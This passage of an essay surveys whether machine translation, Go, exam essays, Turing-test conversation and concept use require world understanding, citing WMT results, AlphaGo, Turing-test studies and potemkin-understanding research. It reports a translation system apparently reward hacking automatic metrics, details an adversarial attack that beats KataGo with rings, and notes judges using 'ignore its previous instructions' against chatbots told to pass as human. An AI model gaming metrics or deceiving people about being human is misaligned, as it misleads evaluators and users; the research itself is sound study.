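The best-known machine translation contest is held every year at the WMT conference. For a long time its organisers could treat human translations as the standard to aim at. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at the contests in which annotators marked and classified every error. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) announced in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the era of large language models had arrived but that machine translation was not solved yet.

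In 2025 the organisers deliberately picked harder texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, with human judging for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, bilingual annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. For two pairs, the score came from a formula based on the type and severity of the errors. Systems that a statistical test couldn't separate went into the same group.

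Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs, and in ten of those it equalled or beat the human translation. Humans made the top group in only six of the 15 pairs for which there was a human version. The average scores for some of the translations from English show how much depended on the language:

| Into | Human translation | Best machine |
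|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Simplified Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb, a contest entry) |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

People can do better than these human scores. The translators were professionals, but their work wasn't checked as thoroughly as a published novel or a sworn legal translation would be. On SlatorPod's *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie*, Kocmi mentions fatigue, time pressure and a ban on starting from machine output. The judges also agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.23 between two annotators' scores on a set of Chinese translations that they all marked. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares several judging methods and finds that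 the winner depends on the method, though it also finds that machines now beat the human version on accuracy.

An extra study of the Serbian translations comes closer to what Hofstadter cared about. A researcher with translation experience marked errors, as well as passages that departed from the original wording but kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. Such passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human version, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini and 5.7% for GemTrans, a middling system that also made a lot of grammatical mistakes. Gemini made fewer errors than the human. The study covered only 40 documents and had one judge, but idiomatic translation no longer looks like something only people do.

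Some of the machines' worst failures had little to do with knowledge of the world. Speech was the hardest material to translate, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The Maasai translations were mostly unusable and often came out in Swahili, and several systems asked for Egyptian Arabic produced formal written Arabic instead. Even the best systems also made mistakes over gender on special test sets, and those mistakes are closer to the problems that Hofstadter and Levesque posed.

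One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair except one, but did noticeably worse with human judges. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this happened because its developers used the same kind of automatic scoring programs to train it. If so, it is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

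Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) uses automatic judges to compare systems on the 2026 contest texts. Six leading general-purpose models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, scored between 87 and 93 out of 100 when allowed to reason before answering. Microsoft's translation service scored 67, and two Chinese commercial services scored 60 and 51. The top two places went to models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Related models did the judging, but a judging model from OpenAI also ranked those two highest.

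Automatic evaluation of translations can still go badly wrong. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a fragment of old film dialogue was to be translated into Kazakh, and the candidate that scored best on all three of the paper's measures was in fluent Russian.

### Was Bar-Hillel right?

His prediction has failed. In 1960 he said that a machine would need a human post-editor to match a qualified translator, and in 1962 that it would never come close without one. By 2025, judges were rating unedited machine translations at least as highly as professional ones in ten language pairs. He had dismissed the proposal that people supply the machine with an encyclopedia of facts, and he was right that they could never have supplied enough. He went wrong because he didn't foresee that a program might pick up a vast number of facts, and some ability to infer others,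 by learning to predict text.

The requirement claim has held up better. Bar-Hillel claimed that translation as good as a professional's needed knowledge of the world, and neither the counting programs nor the networks that Hofstadter tested in 2018 were generally that good. Google Translate didn't refute this in 2006, although millions of people found it useful and it had no knowledge of playpens, because he never said that useful translation needed such knowledge. He thought machines could produce rough translations for a human to correct, and was annoyed that people weren't getting on with it.

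The systems that did succeed are mostly general language models, or specialised ones that developers made by training a general model further. Kocmi and colleagues say that most participants in 2025 used large language models, usually with extra training. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry, in which language models draft a translation, revise it repeatedly and then vote on the best version. The strongest chess programs, by contrast, still can't do anything except play chess. If knowledge of the world were irrelevant to translation, we might expect the strongest translation systems to be just as narrow.

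This is suggestive, but I would not lean on it too heavily in Bar-Hillel's favour.

General models were also trained on far more French, Russian and Japanese than any earlier system, and a better command of these languages would raise their scores even if they had learned nothing about toy boxes. Scores don't depend only on size, either. The largest version of *Hy-MT3*, a specialised translator that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, scored 86 on the 2026 texts, close behind the leading general models.

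Average scores are also a weak test of the claim. Bar-Hillel suspected that sentences like his were rare in some kinds of writing, so a system could translate that writing very well without having to decide which meaning of "pen" was intended. A direct test would compare two translators with an equal command of both languages, only one of which knew how big things are. It is hard to see how anyone could build that pair, because language models learn the words and the facts from the same text.

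## Go, 1997 to 2026

Like chess, Go has exact rules, but no simple formula gives even a rough idea of who is ahead. After Deep Blue's win, people who wanted a game that still required human insight turned to Go. By the early 2000s, machines had largely overtaken humans at draughts, Othello, backgammon and Scrabble as well, and the Taipei Times (2006) reassured readers that humans were still better at Go.

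### Why Go looked harder than chess

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it.

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published two months after Kasparov's defeat, explains why Deep Blue's method wouldn't work for Go. A Go player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess, so four half-moves lead to about 1.6 billion positions instead of 1.5 million. Even with good pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look fourteen half-moves ahead.

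The search would also have been nearly useless because the machine couldn't have judged the positions it reached. Go has no king to lose, and counting each side's territory helps little, since a single stone can lead to the capture of a large, solid-looking structure. Experts look at a group of stones and sense whether it is "alive" (the opponent can never capture it) or "dead" (nothing can save it).

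David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said a program had to play smart, like a person. His own program recognised about 1,100 patterns and considered only five or ten moves each turn, but it was still weak. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, thought a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. He said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer".

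The article says that playing even a decent game of Go takes subtle pattern recognition and intuitive knowledge. It also says that a win over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. A machine could have those abilities without approaching real intelligence.

In *AI-completeness*, a post to the FOM mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2007) called a problem AI-complete if the methods used to build a system that solves it would also let you build systems for every other problem that requires intelligence. He advised anyone still defending chess as AI-complete to switch to Go, where programs were "hopelessly bad", but he conjectured that no two-player strategy game that humans can follow is AI-complete.

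Chow was reasoning partly from Othello, where a player who understands mobility (keeping plenty of moves available while restricting the opponent's) will easily beat one who doesn't. Yet programs overtook all human players with only a few such concepts, because close games end in complicated positions where the right move has no intelligible reason behind it and has to be found by calculation.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

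AlphaGo, built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, used one neural network to cope with the number of moves and another to judge positions.

The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict strong human players' moves in about 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The network let AlphaGo concentrate on a handful of plausible moves out of 200.

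The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the program had played against itself and labeled with that game's result. It served as the evaluation function that nobody had managed to write by hand.

AlphaGo combined these in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The program starts from the current position and walks down the tree of possible moves until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined. It evaluates that position, adds it to the tree, and updates the average value of every move that led there. Then it starts another walk from the top. (The 2016 version evaluated a position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, rough game played out to the end.)

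At each step of a walk, the program needs to decide which move to follow. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule for programs of this type, which amounts to choosing the move with the highest

score = average value + c × prior × √N ÷ (1 + n)

The prior is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has already tried it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, with these invented figures:

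| Move | Average value | Prior | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.55 + 0.06 = 0.61 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 |

A has done best so far, but the search tries B next because the policy network rated it as promising and the search has visited it far less often. If B's average stays at 0.50, its bonus shrinks with every visit, and after eight more visits the search goes back to A. It doesn't try C until much later. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, much as minimax does. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

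The search tree therefore grows deep along good lines of play and barely at all along bad ones. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did.

### Lee Sedol, and programs without human teachers

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016, nineteen years after Hut's forecast, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee won only the fourth game. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that his 78th move, which AlphaGo had not predicted and commentators called brilliant, led to an error by AlphaGo.

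DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random play and learned only from games against itself. A sceptic could compare the original AlphaGo, which had started from human games, to Block's Jones, who borrows his moves from grandmasters, but the comparison did not fit AlphaGo Zero. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value estimate. Training moved the probabilities closer to those produced by the search, and the estimate closer to the actual winner. Because a search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, each round gave the network better moves to imitate. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way, and a later program, MuZero, did so without being given the rules.

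The newspaper's claim about pattern recognition looks about right. Nobody has reached this level in Go by search alone, and the networks do recognise patterns. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so beating a champion was not a sign of general intelligence. Chow's conjecture is a little harder to judge, because it concerns methods, and AlphaGo's methods carried over to other problems much better than Deep Blue's. Those methods depend on a clear result and millions of practice games, though, and writing great novels, Chow's own example of an AI-complete task, offers neither.

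### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues tested whether a program this strong could still have serious weaknesses. They trained a program purely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which its creator, David Wu, had trained using AlphaZero's method.

The attacker's network started with random parameters. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't just imitate KataGo. A normal Go program assumes when it searches ahead that its opponent plays as it does, but the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

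The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and a hand-written rule stopped it. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

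The attacker ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it.

The attacker wins by first building a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of stones, which the attacker then slowly surrounds from outside. For a long time KataGo could save the ring with moves that a person with only a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring, often until just one move before.

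To check that the ring itself was responsible, the researchers changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game. This broke the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged, yet KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Wu suspects that information about liberties travels round the ring inside the network, and that the network can't detect when the information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the ring as very safe. This is still a hypothesis, but the researchers found a few components in a late layer that reacted strongly to whether the ring was complete.

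Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the same attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the KGS server, a version of KataGo, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

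### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings, and within months the original attacker had almost stopped winning. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced the type of network. KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it struggles with large rings, so they trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers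 against all three, with each defender searching 65,536 positions a move:

| Defence | Best new attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All of these attackers used rings. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves.

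The defences did make attacks harder. When the program from the nine rounds searched 512 positions a move, one attacker won 81% of its games against it, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs cut the average probability of falling for the original attack from about 70% to 24%. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, although finding attacks took them 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

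### Does KataGo understand Go?

These losses don't prove that KataGo never understood Go at all. Strong human players also have blind spots, and Kasparov resigned a game against Deep Blue that he could have drawn. The attacker also had an advantage that no human opponent gets, because it could practise endlessly against a player that never learned from its defeats. A human champion who couldn't learn from past games would probably have some exploitable habits too.

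KataGo's blind spot differs from a human champion's mistakes, which usually come in positions that other people find difficult. You can explain the danger of the ring to a novice, who can then avoid it in all its forms. KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, although Tseng and colleagues say these variations make little difference to a human defender. More search doesn't reliably help either. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where it still had a winning move, and it chose a losing move every time.

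A person who knows the rule about liberties can apply it to a ring they have never seen, because the rule doesn't depend on the group's shape. KataGo's network seems to have learned an estimate of safety that works for shapes common in self-play, where rings are rare. Programs of this kind also have trouble with ladders, long diagonal chases that are often the first tactic a beginner learns. Wu gave KataGo a separate hand-written routine for reading them.

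So KataGo's world model has at least one large gap. We can tell it still has a model because it plays superbly in huge numbers of positions that are new to it, which a system that only matched memorised positions couldn't do.

KataGo is still very hard to beat by ordinary means. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11½ points (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). In the second game he chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, and he seems to have won the match by playing normal Go very well. Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew about the ring, had beaten an earlier version after giving it a nine-stone head start.

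A program can win often despite a weakness like this because win rates are averages over the positions that opponents usually produce. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play (beating people or strong programs) from perfect play (choosing a best move in every legal position). KataGo's play is superhuman but not perfect. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before.

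It took an opponent that played bad Go to find KataGo's weakness. Earlier opponents had missed it because they were trying to win by playing good Go. This is a little surprising, because every opponent in Go is trying to make you lose. Dennett thought that aggressive probing would expose a machine that friendly conversation would not, and a serious game of Go looks like aggressive probing.

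## Essays and conversation, 2019 to 2026

Unlike a translator, an essay writer has to supply the ideas, so people have generally assumed that nobody could write several sensible pages about a subject without knowing something about it. Universities set essays for this reason, and Turing made much the same assumption about conversation when he compared the imitation game to an oral examination.

Until 2019 no program could write or converse well enough to test whether those tasks require understanding. ELIZA's successors failed under close questioning, and no program could write a page of connected prose on a subject its makers hadn't prepared. Then OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model that would continue any passage, often fluently and often absurdly.

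### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller argued that programs like GPT-2 could never learn what words mean. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, and understanding as working back from the form to the intention. When someone says "Open the window!", the intention concerns an actual window, which isn't part of the sentence. A program that learns only to predict text is given forms but not intentions, so Bender and Koller concluded that it can't learn the relation between them, however much text it is trained on.

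In a 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A says. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

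The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it has noticed that B tends to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A writes about similar-looking things, so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't give a useful answer, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

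Searle granted that his Chinese room gives perfect answers. Bender and Koller, by contrast, predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because it can't connect its words to the world. They are claiming that conversation requires understanding, and evidence could count against that claim. When they asked GPT-2 what to do if chased by a bear with only sticks at hand, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

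The prediction is the weaker half of their argument. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) objects that the argument alone gives no basis for predictions about tasks done entirely in language. Even if the octopus never learns the relation between "coconut" and coconuts, we don't know how well it might write about them. The paper adds that the argument doesn't justify strong predictions about models that learn from more than text prediction. Almost every model people use now does, since developers also train them on human judgements and often on pictures.

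The octopus also had only two islanders' gossip to learn from, while a large language model has been trained on survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks, written by people who knew what the words referred to. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a lesson plan that challenges the argument, summarises it as saying that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding. The bear question no longer exposes a chatbot in this way, because the chatbot will give A sensible advice. A could use that advice even if it is borrowed, as the moves of Block's Jones were.

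Bender and Koller also say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence against this claim. A language model's list of numbers for a word works like a position on a map, with related words close together. A vision model has a similar map of pictures. The two maps have similar shapes, so researchers can line them up and find the picture that goes with a word. In much the same way, someone with a table of distances between French towns, with the names in code, could identify the towns by fitting the table to an atlas.

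Somebody has to supply the atlas, and researchers often give the program some matching pairs to start from. An octopus that stayed underwater would still never have seen a coconut, but it would have learned a good deal about how the things on the islands are related, and it might find its way around surprisingly quickly if it came ashore.

### Lists of blunders

The psychologist Gary Marcus tested the claim more directly by typing short scenarios into GPT-2 and publishing the continuations that made no sense. He called the system "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis" and wrote that "so far it has failed". Locke's hypothesis is that a mind starts out blank and learns everything from experience.

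GPT-3 followed in 2020, with about a hundred times as many parameters, and answered many of the old questions correctly. Marcus and Ernest Davis then wrote new ones. GPT-3 continued one of their stories by having a lawyer with a stained suit decide to wear a bathing suit to court. By then language models matched people on the trophy-and-suitcase puzzles, and new questions revealed mistakes that this standard test missed.

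In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander used these lists to argue that such flaws tend to disappear in the next version. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he thought the improvement came from more data about how people use words, and that the systems still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

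Alexander declined the bet in June 2022 because he expected to lose. He complained that Marcus couldn't name any kind of reasoning problem that later versions of GPT would never solve. If GPT-2 solved a few such problems and GPT-3 solved more, he thought it was odd to take the unsolved ones as proof that the method was a dead end.

He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is too small a sample to prove much, but the result makes it harder to argue that a silly mistake reveals a missing faculty, since nobody thinks five-year-olds lack whatever part of the mind models the world. Adults can fail such questions too. The Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the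 man said he had only seen black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen.

Alexander suspected that logical reasoning grows out of simpler pattern-matching, given enough brainpower and the right culture, rather than being a separate component that a system either has or lacks. He gave this close to even odds.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker with his own reply. Pinker distinguished two questions raised by language models' blunders. The first was whether people produce language the way GPT-3 does. He thought they plainly didn't, since GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. The second was whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes. He doubted it, because huge training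 sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model.

Pinker also thought that GPT-3 was built to extrapolate text, while people use language to express and perceive intentions. He wrote in June 2022 that this was why nobody used it to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake one. He was right about how people used it then, but his explanation implied that this would not change. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and people now use language models for all three.

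Aaronson expected the rest of the decade to settle much of the argument by showing whether larger models would represent the outside world well, reject absurd premises, stop contradicting themselves and perhaps produce original mathematical proofs. Models have since produced such proofs. Most of the specific blunders on Marcus's early lists disappeared quickly, as Alexander had predicted. Two general faults lasted longer. GPT-4 still made up facts in 2023, and some leading models still contradicted themselves in 2025.

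### Hofstadter in 2023

Aaronson counts Douglas Hofstadter among those who, in 2022, were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Unlike the others, Hofstadter said he was terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

A year later Hofstadter said in an interview that he would never have thought deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that this "just shows that I'm naive." He had come to think that the human mind was less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The prospect of machines far more intelligent than people depressed him, and he thought about it "practically all the time, every single day".

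A language model's output feeds into its later calculations, a bit like someone thinking on paper, so one-way signals are less of a limitation than they sound.

Hofstadter's change of mind carries some weight because he knew the failures of earlier systems well and had much to lose by it. But he seems to have based it mainly on what the models could do, and impressive output had misled experts before, as when Kasparov saw human judgement in Deep Blue's second game.

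### Exam essays, marked blind

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading tested what examiners can infer from written answers by entering GPT-4's work under false student names in five undergraduate psychology exams (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). The markers didn't know about the study. They received 63 machine-written scripts along with 1,134 from real students, who sat the exams at home.

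Seventeen of the 63 exam responses were essays of about 1,500 words, and the rest were sets of four short answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 the exam question, a word count and a request to cite academic literature. When an essay was too short, they told GPT-4 to continue, then joined the pieces without editing them.

Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts as suspicious, none of them essays, and mentioned AI for only two. Excluding those four, the machine's grades were on average just over half a degree class higher than the students', or about five marks out of 100. Only 16% of student scripts beat the machine's median grade in the same exam.

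The final-year exam was an exception, as GPT-4's essays did worse than most students' work. This would fit the idea that GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning, but there were only three essays. Some of the students had probably used AI too, so the comparison with unaided students is uncertain.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a study at Durham University, found a smaller advantage for AI. Human markers gave AI essays an average of 66.4 and essays by people an average of 66.2. Personal writing may be harder for language models. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that these essays count against applicants. An admissions essay is supposed to be about the applicant's own life, and a language model has no information about that life unless someone provides it.

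The claim that writing a good exam essay requires factual knowledge of the subject has held up fairly well. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of psychology text, and nobody has built a program that writes good psychology essays without such training. But examiners also set essays to find out whether students can think with what they know, and an essay shows that only indirectly.

### Three-party Turing tests

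Conversation ought to be a harder test, because the judge can ask follow-up questions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The judges and the human contestants came from the same two groups, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online, and they played 1,023 games.

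Some of the models received only basic instructions, including that they should convince the judge they were human. Others were also told to play a particular character, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The figures show how often judges picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Student judges | Online judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 69% | 76% |
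| Llama 3.1, in character | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% |

Judges had to decide whether GPT-4.5, playing a character, or a real person was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 significantly more than half the time, so they did worse than if they had guessed.

Because five minutes is a short conversation, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

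Other tests have given broadly similar results for text. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes one in Finnish, a language its researchers had expected to be harder for the machine. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. *Who are you?* (2026) mentions a game in which over 1.5 million players each chatted with one partner for two minutes and recognised bots only 60% of the time. Machines are still less convincing in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best spoken system for a person 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real English speakers.

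The table gives good reason to doubt that these results show the machines understood the conversation. GPT-4o contained far more knowledge than ELIZA, yet judges picked the two as human about equally often. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) similarly found that Llama 3 70B imitated group discussions on social media more convincingly than GPT-4o, which is generally the more capable model.

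Judges made small talk in 61% of games, tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and often based their verdicts on style. Ignorance was one of the better signs that a contestant was human, so a model had to keep much of its knowledge out of its answers. Asking about human experiences worked badly, probably because the training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love.

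Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the contestant to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. These tactics are closer to Dennett's "aggressive probing", and he might reasonably say that his unrestricted test hasn't taken place yet.

Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation. The machine always competes with a real person, so to win half its games it has to seem more human than half its opponents. That shows an impressive command of ordinary conversation, but the models managed it reliably only after a person told them what sort of character to play. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that would take.

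### Knowing the definition

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes an assumption that exams rely on about how people misunderstand concepts. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts every possible example into those that fit and those that don't. For haiku, f gives 1 for each text that counts as a haiku and 0 for each that doesn't. Only one function, f*, is correct, and people who misunderstand haiku have a different one. Someone who thinks that the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

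People misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, so a small set of questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone, can rule out all of those misunderstandings. A person who answers every question correctly must have f*, the correct interpretation of the concept. A language model might answer them all correctly using an interpretation no human would have, and still go wrong on other questions. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A model could also pass Dennett's great-city test this way and still go wrong elsewhere.

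GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't.

In another example, Claude 3.5 correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. The researchers then had it write and answer a related question, in which someone at a family reunion tells you, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." The model answered that you are third cousins. This is correct because the brothers are great-grandfathers, one yours and one the speaker's, so their parents are great-great-grandparents to you both, one generation further back than for second cousins. But when the researchers showed the model the same question and answer separately and asked whether the answer was correct, it said no.

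In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined a concept correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this error rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that guessing scores 1. The models also failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example, and just as often when asked to edit one so that it did or didn't fit.

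One objection is that giving a definition is too easy a test, since many students can recite the quadratic formula but can't use it. The researchers therefore looked at cases where a model had also classified several examples correctly, and found that its later answers were only modestly more reliable.

The tasks may also simply have been hard. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and they give convincing examples, but they didn't test a comparison group of people on the same tasks. One task was to invent a table of payoffs for a game, with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Many people who can define the term would make mistakes on that task. Another was to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular psychological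 bias, where the right answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists.

Results also varied widely between subjects. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, while two other models failed every time they had to construct a game. This variation looks more like uneven skill than a general inability to apply definitions.

Self-contradiction is harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of the right answer. When models produced examples and then had to classify them, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did so 2% of the time or less. This suggests that much of the inconsistency came from answering without enough reasoning first. But both models did badly on the procedure that produced the cousins example, where o3-mini's grading was wrong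 by its own standard about a third of the time.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The point about exams still applies to newer models, because it concerns what a good answer can prove. A first-class essay is strong evidence that a student could also handle a related question in an unfamiliar form, because few students who lack that ability can write one. The same essay from a language model is weaker evidence, so someone has to test the model on the related question directly.

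## Programming and mathematical proof, 1961 to 2026

A computer can run a program to see whether it works and can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, whereas someone has to read an exam essay to mark it. This let developers train language models much harder on programming and mathematics than on essays. People had argued that machines lacked something essential in both fields. They said that programmers need to know about the world their software will serve, and that mathematicians have an insight that no computation can supply.

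### What a programmer has to know

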